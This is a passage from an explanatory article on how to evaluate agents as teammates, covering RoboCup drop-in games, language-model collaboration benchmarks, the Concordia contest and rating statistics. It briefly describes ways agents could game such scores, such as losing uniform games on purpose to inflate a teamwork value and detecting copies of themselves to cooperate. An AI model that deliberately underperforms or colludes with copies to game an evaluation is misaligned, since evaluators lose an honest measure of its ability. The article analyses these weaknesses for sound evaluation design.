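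The corrected ranking is close to the ranking by goal difference. UT Austin Villa and FCPortugal lead both, and CIT3D and Nexus3D are at the bottom. The biggest change is that FUT-K drops from third to sixth, because its skill predicted an average of +0.52 goals and it achieved only +0.03. The rankings may be similar because laboratories that build skilled players also build better teammates, or because the correction leaves some of the skill in the score.

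### What uniform teams measure

MacAlpine and Stone acknowledge that a uniform team's results may also reflect how well the copies coordinate. This can considerably distort the teamwork value.

Suppose two entrants are equally skilled and equally good with strangers, but one has private passing signals that improve its uniform team's result by one goal against each of nine opponents. With five entrants per side, the result expected of it in mixed games rises by $9/(5\times 9)=0.2$ goals. If the signals don't help with strangers, its teamwork value falls by 0.2. This penalty is larger than the average penalty of 0.15 for getting in partners' way in the controlled test.

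The same arithmetic raises the teamwork value of an entrant whose copies coordinate badly. An entrant could even raise its value by losing uniform games on purpose, gaining 0.2 for every extra goal it let in per game.

The controlled test couldn't detect this problem because normal and poor teammates behaved identically with their own copies, so private coordination was the same for both. In the 2015 analysis, the reference agents had a private advantage because they told their own copies where they were about to kick the ball. Every player in a uniform team could use this information, but only one other player in a mixed team could. This probably made the reference agents' expected results too high, which would make the other entrants look better by comparison.

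Tests of language models show more clearly how much coordination matters, because one model can often attempt the whole task alone. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle. Each model first worked alone with all the information. Then two copies of the model each received half the information and had to solve the puzzle by exchanging messages.

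The pairs lost an average of 28% of the solo score, and the weakest models lost about half. Combining two partial descriptions could lower the score by itself, so the researchers also gave both halves to a single copy of the model. It kept 93–99% of the solo score, so most of the pairs' loss came from working together.

If an evaluator judged these models' skill by their results with a copy, the weakest would look even weaker than they are. Sun and colleagues also told the copies to give sources for their claims, ask each other questions, combine what they knew and recheck the answer. These instructions recovered about 38% of the loss, with a 95% interval from 24% to 52%, without any change to the underlying models.

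The maze experiments of Davidson and colleagues support the same conclusion. Nearly all of their 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, and grok-3 did worse with its copy than the smaller grok-3-mini did with its own. But copies can also work better together than different models do. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini each did better with a copy than with each other. After accounting for factors such as model strength, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies than between different models.

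A uniform team's result therefore reflects individual skill, the difficulty of coordinating, and the advantage of a familiar partner. The size of the last two effects in football is unknown because these experiments involved pairs of language models, mostly from 2025. Testing the agent alone, where a task allows it, avoids both effects.

### Human judges at RoboCup

A person watching a match can see things that the result doesn't reveal, such as a well-timed pass that a teammate wastes. For this reason, the real-robot drop-in events combined match results with scores from human judges. Genter and colleagues describe how the organisers changed the criteria each year:

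| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judges scoring each game** | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| **What they scored** | One teamwork mark from 0 to 10 | Passing, receiving passes, pushing teammates and taking part | Good and bad team play, positioning and taking part |
| **Match result used** | Goal difference | Goal difference | Win, draw or loss |
| **Correlation between judge and match rankings** | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

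In 2013, the organisers told the judges to ignore individual skill, so that a clumsy robot could still earn full marks. The same three judges watched all four games and had to track all ten robots. In 2014, each judge watched only one team per half and gave 1 to 4 points for a useful pass, 1 to 3 for receiving one and −2 for pushing a teammate. The 2015 criteria were simpler, partly because judges had found the previous ones confusing.

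The judges corrected one flaw in the match results. A robot that was due to play received its team's goal difference even if it never went onto the pitch. In 2014, UTH-CAR missed most of its games and had an average goal difference of −0.50, the same as NTU RoboPAL, which did play. The judges gave UTH-CAR −15.6 points per half and NTU RoboPAL 1.6.

Genter and colleagues interpret the weak correlation in 2014 as a sign that judges and goal difference measured different qualities. They may be partly right, but noise in either score would also weaken the correlation. Each entrant played only about six games that year. The judges came from the competing teams, often had little time to learn the criteria and rarely gave the written reasons the rules required. Genter and colleagues call the judge scores a loose approximation of each robot's ability as a teammate.

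One way to separate these explanations is to compare the scores that different judges gave the same robot in the same half. If the judges agreed with one another but not with the goal difference, they were probably seeing something the result didn't reflect. The high correlation in 2013 is also hard to interpret, because there were only six entrants and the judges could see who was winning.

Combining the scores caused further problems. In 2013, the organisers wanted the judges and the goals to count equally, but the judge averages ranged only from 3.4 to 6.7 while the rescaled goal differences ranged from −11 to 10, so the goals had much more influence on the ranking. In 2014, UTH-CAR's extremely low judge score stretched the scale so far that 21 of the other 22 entrants scored above 54 out of 100, which reduced the judges' influence.

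The criteria also affected how entrants designed their robots. In 2014, some entrants avoided playing in goal because they thought a goalkeeper had fewer chances to earn points from the judges. The 2015 criteria explicitly rewarded positioning to intercept a shot, and more robots played in goal. Seven entrants mentioned goalkeeping in their strategy descriptions that year, and only B-Human said it avoided the role, because it expected to contribute more in the field. Genter and colleagues think the new scoring probably caused the change.

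The entrants with the highest combined scores didn't necessarily work well together. In both years, the top five formed a team and played the winner of the main competition. The 2014 team did respectably, losing 4–2 to an opponent that had conceded only one goal in seven games. The 2015 team lost 5–0, and several of its players repeatedly went for the ball at the same time. Genter and colleagues suggest that these robots had learned not to rely on weak partners and couldn't adjust to capable ones.

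### The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark

The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark tries to keep individual ability out of the score by first checking that a model can do each task alone. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, published in November 2026, describes the benchmark's 240 tasks, which come from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and coding problems. The tasks cover eight parts of teamwork, including sharing information, handling conflict and taking over another model's unfinished work.

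Each task has three versions:

1. The model works alone with all the facts.
2. It joins a small team in which a scripted teammate behaves well.
3. It joins the same kind of team, but the scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding an important fact.

In the takeover tasks, the second version instead has the model start the work itself. The third version runs three times, and only these runs count towards the score. A model's score for each of the eight parts of teamwork is its average over the tasks it passed alone, and its overall score is the average of those eight scores.

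The scripted teammate chooses from fixed lines according to how the model responds. Other language models label the responses, and code checks the final outcome. In a sample of 40 messages, people chose the same label as these models 82.5% of the time. The script makes the partners much more consistent than they are in a RoboCup match, though real teammates would vary more.

The study tested 19 models. These seven, at their default settings or the lightest available, cover the range of results:

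| Model | Tasks passed alone | Score with a well-behaved teammate | Score with a problem teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 230 | 96.8 | 76.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 97.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 | 95.9 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 186 | 96.7 | 65.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 201 | 88.1 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 202 | 86.1 | 39.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 129 | 64.6 | 19.1 |

The second version is useful because spreading the facts over several teammates can be enough to make a model fail. The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost only about 3 points in a well-behaved team and another 25 when a teammate caused a problem. The corresponding losses for the open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 17 and 42 points. These figures exclude the takeover tasks.

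The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests on resisting unsafe requests and reporting misconduct. They did much worse with an upset colleague who had withdrawn from the work (45%) and in negotiations with a pushy teammate (14%). In the negotiations, they usually asked what the teammate needed, then accepted a worse deal than the best available.

Giving in is not clearly bad teamwork. The deals the leading models reached under pressure averaged 95% of the best possible total. The scoring rule gives half a point for standing firm without finding the best deal and nothing for giving in, which gave Nemotron 3 Ultra, the second-weakest model overall, the highest negotiation score. It came last when the researchers instead scored the value of the agreements, counting no valid agreement as zero.

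### What the solo requirement does to comparisons

Scoring each model only on the tasks it passes alone gives models different tests. This can favour a weak model if the tasks it fails alone are also the hardest for teamwork.

Suppose there are ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. Working alone, a weak model passes only the easy tasks, and a strong one passes all 20. Each model is then paired with a problem teammate and scored on the tasks it passed alone. The weak model succeeds on eight of its ten tasks and scores 80%. The strong model succeeds on nine easy tasks and five hard ones, so it scores 70%. The weak model ranks first even though the strong one did better on the ten tasks they both took.

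The benchmark has this bias, but it is small. Among the models that passed nearly everything alone, scores tended to be slightly lower on tasks that many other models had failed alone. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each model would have scored on the tests it skipped. Including these estimates lowered the ten highest scores by an average of 0.1 points and the other 15 by an average of 1.8. Some models have two scores because they ran at two settings. Nemotron 3 Ultra's score fell the most, by 3.9 points, and no score moved more than two places in the ranking.

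They also compared every pair of models using only the tasks that both had passed alone. The order matched the leaderboard in 294 of 300 pairs. Differences of a few points between models with very different solo results still deserve caution, particularly in scores for a single part of teamwork. When a model had only 10 to 19 scored tasks in a part, the adjustment changed its score by 6.8 points on average.

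Another weakness is that each model attempts the solo version of a task only once. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks alone. It will pass about ten, and those will count towards its score. It may then fail the team version of about five of them for lack of individual skill, even if its teamwork is perfect. Requiring several solo passes would reduce this problem but leave fewer tasks to score.

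Even with the solo requirement, teamwork scores are also correlated with general ability. Across 17 models, a public index of general capability accounts for 85% of the variation in these scores. More capable models may really be better teammates, since noticing a teammate's problem takes ability too. But a model that can barely do its own job may also have little attention left for its teammates.

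An earlier experiment with some of the benchmark's tasks supports the second explanation. The tasks required a model to do something nobody had asked it to do, such as helping a struggling colleague. Three leading models did so in 92% of runs when they had little other work, but in only 72% when they were busy. A model can therefore pass a task alone and still fail in a team because it has too much to do.

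General capability doesn't explain some large differences between models as teammates. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are less than a point apart on the index, but 11 points apart as teammates. The study also measures how far each model scores above or below what its capability predicts, much as MacAlpine and Stone subtract an expected goal difference. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each score at least 10 points above the prediction.

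This comparison helps researchers find models that are unusually good or bad teammates for their ability. It is less useful for someone choosing a teammate, because subtracting the prediction also removes any teamwork skill that comes with greater ability. A weak model could score well above its prediction and still help the team less than a strong model that scores below its own.

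## Drawing up line-ups when entrants partner one another

In a test with a fixed pool, the evaluator chooses the partners before any candidate plays. A contest instead uses the entrants as one another's partners, so each entrant's score depends on who else entered and which of them it happened to play with.

A contest is an easy way to get partners from many laboratories that wrote their programs independently, but the organisers can't control what those partners are like. In RoboCup SPL's *2016 Drop-in Player Strategies*, a team called HULKs explains that it used that year's real-robot event to test new features and that its robot ignored every message from its teammates, which still had to share the result of each game.

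### Strong entrants get weaker partners

An entrant can't be its own partner, so the strongest entrant always plays with weaker ones, while the others sometimes play with the strongest.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a single cooperative team of $K$ members plays at a time, the organisers draw the members at random from $N$ entrants, and the team's score is the average of its members' strengths. Let $m$ be the average strength of all the entrants, and let one entrant have strength $m+d$. The other $N-1$ entrants must then average $m-\frac{d}{N-1}$, and the expected score of this entrant's teams is

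$$\frac{1}{K}\left[(m+d)+(K-1)\left(m-\frac{d}{N-1}\right)\right]=m+d\,\frac{N-K}{K(N-1)}.$$

With a fixed outside pool, every candidate has the same partners on average, so in teams of $K$, a candidate whose strength is $d$ above average leads by $d/K$ in the score. When ten entrants partner one another in teams of five, that lead is $d/9$. For example, if an entrant is 18 points stronger than average, its partners come from the other nine, who are on average 2 points weaker than average. Its teams lead by $(18-4\times2)/5=2$ points, compared with 3.6 points with a fixed pool.

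The effect fades as the contest grows:

| Entrants, in teams of five | Share of a strength lead that appears in the score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| Fixed outside pool | 0.20 |

With five entrants, only one team is possible, so they all get the same score. In larger contests, the entrants keep their order because the formula shrinks every lead by the same factor. The smaller leads are harder to distinguish from luck, though, and leads from contests of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

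In football, an entrant can't be its own opponent either, so a strong entrant faces slightly weaker opponents as well as having slightly weaker partners. If the goal difference equals the difference between the two sides' average strengths, the lead is $\frac{N}{K(N-1)}d$. With ten entrants and five on each side, that is $2d/9$, slightly more than the $d/5$ with a fixed pool.

### When the order changes too

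The ranking is reliable only if a team's score is the sum of its members' strengths. Suppose four entrants, A to D, have strengths of 10, 8, 6 and 4 and play in pairs. In the fixed-pool test, each entrant plays with one copy of each of the four programs, including its own. In the last two columns, B and D share a convention that adds 3 points whenever they play together.

| Entrant | Fixed pool | Contest | Fixed pool, with B–D convention | Contest, with B–D convention |
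|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.50 | 8.00 | 8.50 | 8.00 |
| B | 7.50 | 7.33 | 8.25 | 8.33 |
| C | 6.50 | 6.67 | 6.50 | 6.67 |
| D | 5.50 | 6.00 | 6.25 | 7.00 |

Without the convention, the contest narrows the gaps between entrants but doesn't change their order. With the convention, A wins the fixed-pool test but B wins the contest, because A's best partner is a copy of itself and the contest never pairs A with one. D also overtakes C in the contest.

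The entry list matters just as much. If D had not entered, A would have beaten B by 8.5 to 8 with no change to either program.

### How RoboCup draws its teams

The simulation events at RoboCup 2013 used a scheduling algorithm that MacAlpine and colleagues published, and the real-robot event adopted it a year later. The algorithm fills the two sides of a game alternately, one entrant at a time. For each place it picks the available entrant that comes first on these criteria, using each one only to break ties on those above it:

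1. It has played the fewest games.
2. It has played against the fewest of the opponents already chosen.
3. It has played with the fewest of the teammates already chosen.
4. Its most frequent opponent or teammate has come up the fewest times.
5. Its most frequent opponent has come up the fewest times.
6. Its most frequent teammate has come up the fewest times.
7. A random draw decides.

Suppose A and B have played against C and D while E and F sat out. In the next game, E and F are placed first, one on each side, because they haven't played yet. The other four are tied for the place beside E, and a random draw gives it to A. The last place, beside F, goes to B because C and D have already played against A. A and B were teammates in the first game and are now opponents.

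In the 2013 version, the schedule ends once every entrant has played against every other. The version MacAlpine and Stone describe also requires every pair of entrants to have been teammates.

This algorithm is greedy, so it makes the best choice for the next place without looking ahead. It evens out the number of games each entrant plays and varies their partners and opponents. It ignores those partners' and opponents' skill, so an entrant can still get several weak partners in a short contest. It also doesn't balance groups of three or more, which matters if, for example, a team has no defender when three particular entrants play together.

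In the 3D simulation event, each player also gets a random shirt number from 2 to 11 at the start of a game. If a program uses its number to decide where to play, the number acts as a seat. An entrant with two players can hold at most eight of the ten numbers in four games, so a contest that short can't test it in all ten.

The 2D organisers reduced the teams from 11 players to seven because most entrants had built on the same published code, which contained default formations for 11. In full teams, their players could have taken up a shared formation without real ad hoc teamwork.

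### A few games out of millions

How many different games are possible? If two sides of $K$ entrants meet, the number of match-ups is

$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{N}{K}\binom{N-K}{K}.$$

The number grows very quickly with the number of entrants:

| Event | Entrants | Per side | Possible match-ups | Games played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D simulation, 2013 | 10 | 5 | 126 | 4 |
| 2D simulation, 2013 | 9 | 3 | 840 | 7 |
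| Later analysis of the 2015 3D event | 15 | 5 | 378,378 | 1,000 |
| Real robots, 2014 | 25 | 5 | 412 million | 15 |
| Real robots, 2015 | 27 | 5 | 1.06 billion | 19 |

The 2013 real-robot event had only four games, each with ten places for six entrants to fill, so most entrants supplied two robots at a time. The published averages are all multiples of one sixth or one seventh of a goal, so a game must have counted twice for any entrant with two robots in it. The draw alone therefore gave some results more weight than others.

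*Benchmarking Robot Cooperation without Pre-Coordination*, by Genter, Laue and Stone, describes the 2014 schedule. Each robot was due to play six games with four teammates in each, exactly enough to play once with each of the 24 other robots. In practice, each robot had between 18 and 22 different teammates, and no two robots were teammates more than three times. The algorithm would have needed 27 games to put every robot on a team with every other.

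For 2015, the organisers halved the length of a game to ten minutes. They played 19 games in 190 minutes, compared with 15 games in 300 minutes the year before, and each robot had 21 to 26 different teammates. Shorter games are sensible when the draw matters this much, although each result depends more on luck.

They also announced the teams as late as they could, between 30 minutes and several hours before a game, so that entrants had little chance to coordinate in advance.

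Replaying the 2013 3D event changed the ranking considerably, as the 2D replays had. FCPortugal and Bahia3D tied for second place in the original four games, each with an average goal difference of +0.75. Across 630 replayed games, FCPortugal averaged +1.16 and Bahia3D −0.38. BoldHearts won the original event but came fourth in the replays, while UT Austin Villa rose from a tie for seventh to second.

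Genter and colleagues report, citing a private message and giving no data, that the organisers of the 2014 3D event found that goal differences settled only after about half of all possible match-ups. This can't be a general rule, because half of the match-ups is 63 with ten entrants but more than 200 million with 25. The reliability of an average depends much more on how many games and partners each entrant has had than on the share of match-ups played. The 15-entrant analysis used 1,000 games, less than 0.3% of the possible match-ups, but each entrant played in about 667 games.

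### When a robot doesn't turn up

Twenty-five robots registered for the 2014 event and 23 took part. The other two withdrew too late for the organisers to change the schedule, so at least 12 of the 150 places stayed empty and some games were not five against five.

Genter and colleagues think the absences had little effect because they were spread over many teammates and opponents. That is probably true of the event as a whole, but small differences affected the ranking. Each entrant played six games, so one goal changed its average goal difference by 0.17, which was the gap between the robots tied for tenth on that measure and those tied for 13th.

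In 2014, robots that missed games, such as UTH-CAR, still received their teams' results. The 2015 rules gave 2 points for a win, 1 for a draw, 0 for a loss and −2 to a robot that never entered the game. Two entrants averaged −2, so they missed every game. Each was scheduled for at least seven, which left at least 14 places empty.

The penalty removes the reward for staying away, but it doesn't compensate the teammates who had to play with four robots. A substitute running a published program would help them more. The 2D event did something similar when it gave both sides the same standard goalkeeper, though a real-robot event would also need a spare robot.

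### Predicting games that nobody played

Since playing every match-up is rarely possible, MacAlpine and Stone use the games that did take place to predict the rest. Their model has three kinds of coefficient. Each entrant has a strength $S$, each pair has a coefficient $T$ for how well the two work together, and each pair also has a coefficient $O$ for how one does against the other. The predicted goal difference between sides $A$ and $B$ is

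$$\sum_{a\in A}S_a-\sum_{b\in B}S_b+\sum_{\text{pairs in }A}T-\sum_{\text{pairs in }B}T+\sum_{a\in A,\;b\in B}O_{a,b}.$$

Suppose P and Q, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2, play against R and S, with strengths of 0.3 and 0. Based on strengths alone, P and Q have an advantage of 0.4 goals. P and Q get in each other's way, which reduces the advantage by 0.3, and R and S combine well, which reduces it by another 0.1, to zero. If P does 0.2 better than usual against R and the other opponent coefficients are zero, the model predicts that P and Q will win by 0.2 goals on average.

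Least-squares regression finds the coefficients that minimize the squared error on the played games. $N$ entrants require $N^2$ coefficients, which is 100 for ten entrants and 225 for 15. Each pair must play with and against each other at least once. The scheduling algorithm can arrange that in five games for ten entrants, but five results are far too few to estimate the coefficients well.

MacAlpine and Stone tried the method on their two ten-entrant contests between robots with different walking speeds, for which they already had complete results. They fitted the model to half of the match-ups and predicted the others. They then compared each entrant's predicted average with its average over the full 1,260 games:

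| | Average of half the games | Half the games plus predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, smaller differences in skill | 0.00064 | 0.00032 |
| Mean squared error, larger differences in skill | 0.0031 | 0.0009 |
| Neighbours in the wrong order, smaller differences | 3 pairs | 1 pair |
| Neighbours in the wrong order, larger differences | 2 pairs | 1 pair |

The typical error fell from about 0.025 to 0.018 goals in one contest and from 0.055 to 0.030 in the other. These errors are somewhat understated because the full set of games includes the half that the researchers used for the predictions.

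The two contests can't show whether the pair coefficients help, because all ten entrants played in every game, which makes teamwork indistinguishable from individual strength in the model. Suppose two entrants are worth an extra goal when they play together. The model adds 1 when they are both on side $A$, subtracts 1 when they are both on side $B$, and adds nothing when they are on opposite sides. Giving each of them an extra half goal of strength has the same effect in all three cases. The same argument applies to opponent coefficients, with half a goal added to one entrant's strength and half a goal subtracted from the other's.

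So the improvement came entirely from estimating ten strengths and correcting for an uneven draw. It is still useful, but a simpler model would have given the same predictions.

In the 15-entrant contest, five entrants sat out each game, so the pair coefficients could make a difference. Predictions changed the averages by at most 0.07 goals, and the order changed only in that FUT-K moved ahead of BahiaRT. Nobody played the remaining 377,378 match-ups, so we don't know whether the swap corrected an error or introduced one.

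A model of pairs also misses effects that depend on the whole team. For example, a second goalkeeper adds much less than the first, whichever two robots they are. But the method can easily handle absences. An organiser could treat an empty place as another entrant with its own strength, then predict how a team would have done with all its robots.

### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, drew partners from both a fixed pool and the other entrants. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Each agent was a program built around the same small language model, Gemma 2, so that richer teams couldn't win by using a better model.

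The agents played text-based scenarios about haggling over fruit, agreeing on a pub, organising a strike, forming an alliance between villages and competing on a reality show. Players had private as well as shared interests, so the contest only partly fits the definition of ad hoc teamwork. As in Melting Pot, copies of the candidate made up the majority of players in some scenarios and the minority in others.

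It ran in three stages:

1. For two months, entrants could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored on public scenarios.
2. The organisers tested the final agents in new scenarios with partners that the entrants hadn't seen.
3. The five leading agents and a baseline called Rational Agent then played with one another.

Rankings in the second stage depended heavily on the ranking method. The organisers mainly used Elo, a rating system from chess, but also applied three voting rules, which treat test results as votes that rank the agents. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats by majority vote. Ranked Pairs accepts the clearest majorities first and skips any that would contradict them. Iterative Maximal Lotteries finds the agent, or the random mixture of agents, that no rival beats on average, then removes those agents and repeats. A fifth method applied Iterative Maximal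 Lotteries to individual runs instead of averages.

| Agent | Elo | Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Individual runs | Final, by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Super Agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 |
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 |
| V2V Agent | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | 9 | – |
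| Rational Agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 |

In the final, Elo and the three voting rules all put cgcal first, Fluffyagent second and Loss Aversion Agent third. Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents came out on top with every ranking method, but that isn't true of the earlier stage, where cgcal ranked anywhere from second to 13th depending on the method. Two of the voting rules would have put V2V Agent in the final, which would have given the other finalists a different partner.

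MegaMind, the clear favourite after the second stage, came last in the final by Elo, below the baseline, and fourth under the voting rules. It chose among several "expert" personalities to counter the other players, whereas cgcal sought common ground while still pursuing its own profit. MegaMind's approach may have worked better with the organisers' partners than with the other finalists, but the contest didn't test this explanation.

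Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score in each scenario, and only five did significantly better than Rational Agent. Some entrants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the new ones, which suggests that they had fitted their agents too closely to the public ones. Today's far stronger language models might do much better, so these results are mainly useful for understanding the contest's design.

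Playing with copies also gave entrants an incentive to recognise them. Two entrants, Secret AIgent and Sherlock, tried to detect copies of themselves and cooperate with them. They finished 20th and 23rd by Elo, so this didn't help them much, but a better version could raise an entrant's score without improving its play with unfamiliar partners.

### What Elo and TrueSkill assume about teams

Elo gives each player a single number. If $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the ratings of two players, the expected result for $a$, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

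$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}.$$

On this scale, MegaMind's 24-point lead over cgcal in the second stage means an expected result of only 0.53, so it isn't very surprising that cgcal finished ahead in the final. cgcal's 128-point lead there corresponds to an expected result of 0.68.

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for games in which one player's win is the other's loss. A cooperative contest has no opponents, so the organisers have to create wins and losses, for example by comparing two agents' scores on the same scenario. This avoids the problem of different scales, but a narrow win then counts as much as a large one. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) adds that Elo assumes constant skill between games and doesn't track how uncertain a rating is. The assumption of constant skill is reasonable for a fixed program. The uncertainty matters more when entrants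 play only a few games.

Elo works well when one entrant supplies the whole team. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) is a benchmark for battles between teams of five, in which entrants compete against the nine strongest so far. Each pair of entrants plays 200 games in sets of two, with the same random seed but the starting ends swapped. A model then gives each entrant a single rating on an Elo scale. Because one entrant supplies all five players, its rating can reflect how well they coordinate.

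Mixed teams don't stay together, and 15 entrants can form 3,003 different teams of five. We would learn little about the individual entrants from giving each team its own Elo rating.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, rates the players instead. It describes each player's skill by a mean and a standard deviation, which start at 25 and 8.33, and updates both after every game. According to *Evaluating Team Skill Aggregation in Online Competitive Games* (2021), a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, and most later systems do much the same. Two players rated 30 and 20 therefore get the same team rating as two players rated 25.

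*The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (2020) criticises TrueSkill for treating teammates' performances as independent and ignoring the interactions between them, which are what ad hoc teamwork is about. If B and D win because they share a convention, TrueSkill raises both ratings, and B's rating then overstates how well it will play with someone else. MacAlpine and Stone note that neither system separates skill from teamwork.

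More games with varied partners make such ratings more accurate, but the ratings still depend on who entered. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings* that repeated or similar strategies distort the ratings of others that counter or complement them. In the contest between A, B, C and D, adding a second copy of D would give B another partner that shares its convention and increase B's lead over A from 0.33 to 0.75 points.

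Some ranking methods resist the effects of adding clones. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) explains that clones can change Elo ratings, whereas Ranked Pairs keeps the same winner in the classical voting setting, where a clone always ranks right next to the original. Marris and colleagues developed a rating that clones don't affect, even in games with many players and partly shared interests. These guarantees apply to clones among the agents being ranked, but a clone that also plays as a partner can change the other agents' results before anyone ranks them.

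The Concordia organisers banned multiple entries from one participant and entries that overlapped substantially. This rule removes obvious clones, but partial ones are harder to exclude. In RoboCup's real-robot league, B-Human has published its software framework, and three of the top four entrants in 2014 used it (B-Human, Nao Devils and TJArk). Genter and colleagues doubt that it gave them an advantage, because many weaker entrants used it too.

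## How many games, partners and training runs are needed

Playing more games gives a more precise average, but only for the agents that played. If 2,000 games all involve the same four partners, repeating the test with four others may change the result a lot. Better scheduling and predicted games, as in the RoboCup events, can reduce the effect of an unlucky draw, but they don't add new partners.

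### Four sources of variation

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a learning method does with a certain kind of partner. The evaluator trains the method $S$ times, draws $P$ partners from a large pool and plays $E$ games with every combination of a training run and a partner. The scores will vary because some partners are easier to work with, some runs produce better agents, a particular run may suit a particular partner unusually well or badly, and chance affects each game.

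If $v_P$, $v_S$, $v_{PS}$ and $v_E$ are the variances from these sources (the squares of their standard deviations), the variance of the overall average is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{v_P}{P} + \frac{v_S}{S} + \frac{v_{PS}}{PS} + \frac{v_E}{PSE}.$$

The standard error is the square root of this sum. Only the last term contains $E$, so extra games with the same agents can't reduce the other three.

Suppose the standard deviations are 20 points for partners, 10 for runs, 10 for their combinations and 30 for chance. With 4 partners, 5 runs and 100 games per pairing, the variance is

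$$\frac{400}{4} + \frac{100}{5} + \frac{100}{20} + \frac{900}{2{,}000} = 100 + 20 + 5 + 0.45 = 125.45,$$

and the standard error is 11.2 points. Chance is the largest source of variation in a single game, yet it contributes less than 1% of this total. Here is what other designs would achieve:

| Partners | Runs | Games per pairing | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 13.0 |
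| 4 | 5 | 100 | 2,000 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 200 | 4,000 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 100 | 4,000 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 100 | 4,000 | 8.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 10 | 2,000 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 50 | 1 | 2,000 | 3.5 |

Doubling the number of partners reduces the standard error to 8.5 points, while doubling the number of games barely changes it. Even going from 20 games to 2,000 with the same agents reduces the error less than doubling the partners does. An evaluator who treated the 2,000 games as independent would report a standard error of less than 1 point, which is less than a tenth of the correct value.

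The same formula can help plan a test. To reduce the standard error to 5 points with 100 games per pairing, the evaluator would need 85 partners with five training runs, but only 28 with ten. Five runs require so many more partners because variation between the runs alone contributes 4.5 points to the standard error, however many partners there are.

Someone who wants to buy one finished agent doesn't need to know how other training runs would have turned out, so $S$ is 1 and the $v_S$ term drops out. The combination term remains, because this agent may happen to suit the partners in the test. With four partners and 100 games each, the standard error is 11.3, so the buyer needs more partners too.

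Nobody knows the four variances in advance, and a small pilot estimates them only roughly. If the standard deviation across four partners is 20 points, the standard deviation for the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 75, even if partner difficulty follows a bell curve. Intervals should also be wider when there are few partners. A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors on each side, but it should extend about three when there are only four partners and differences between them are the main source of error.

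Pools also differ greatly in how much their partners vary. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, trained agents for a moon-landing game in which one player fires the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They tested the agents with four pools of 15 partners. In the three pools from standard training methods, the standard deviation between partners was 7 to 29 points. Partners in the fourth pool had human-like reaction delays and limited perception, and the standard deviation between them was over 100 points for every type of agent. With 15 partners, the standard error from the choice of partners is therefore 2 to 7 points for the standard pools and at least 26 for the fourth.

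### Why a full rotation of seats adds no error

Playing the same number of games in each seat keeps seating from adding uncertainty to the average score, even if scores differ widely between seats. For the candidate that averages 90 points in seat 1 and 40 in seat 2, assigning seats at random would add a standard error of $25/\sqrt{10} = 7.9$ points to a ten-game average.

The reason is that the two seats are the only ones in the game. A sample of partners leaves out other partners that might have given a different result, but a full rotation leaves out no seats. In general, drawing $n$ different items from a list of $N$ multiplies the usual sampling variance by

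$$\frac{N-n}{N-1},$$

which is zero when the sample is the whole list. The same rule applies to partners if the evaluator only cares about a particular list of ten. Testing five of them leaves 5/9 of the usual variance, and testing all ten leaves none.

For the full benefit, the candidate has to play with each partner in every seat. Otherwise it may happen to meet a difficult partner mostly in its weaker seat. The evaluator should also average over the seats before calculating a standard error. A single standard deviation over all the games would treat the 50-point gap between the seats as noise and make the interval too wide.

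### What two candidates gain from sharing partners

The 2010 test gives both candidates the same tasks and partners, and this can greatly reduce the number of games. If each candidate's score in a round has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two scores have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference in one round is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

A hard task or a weak partner lowers both scores, so much of its effect disappears from the difference.

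How many rounds does it take to detect a real difference of $\delta$ points? Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists, known as 80% power. This requires about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

independent rounds. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk (for a test that allows either candidate to be better) and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

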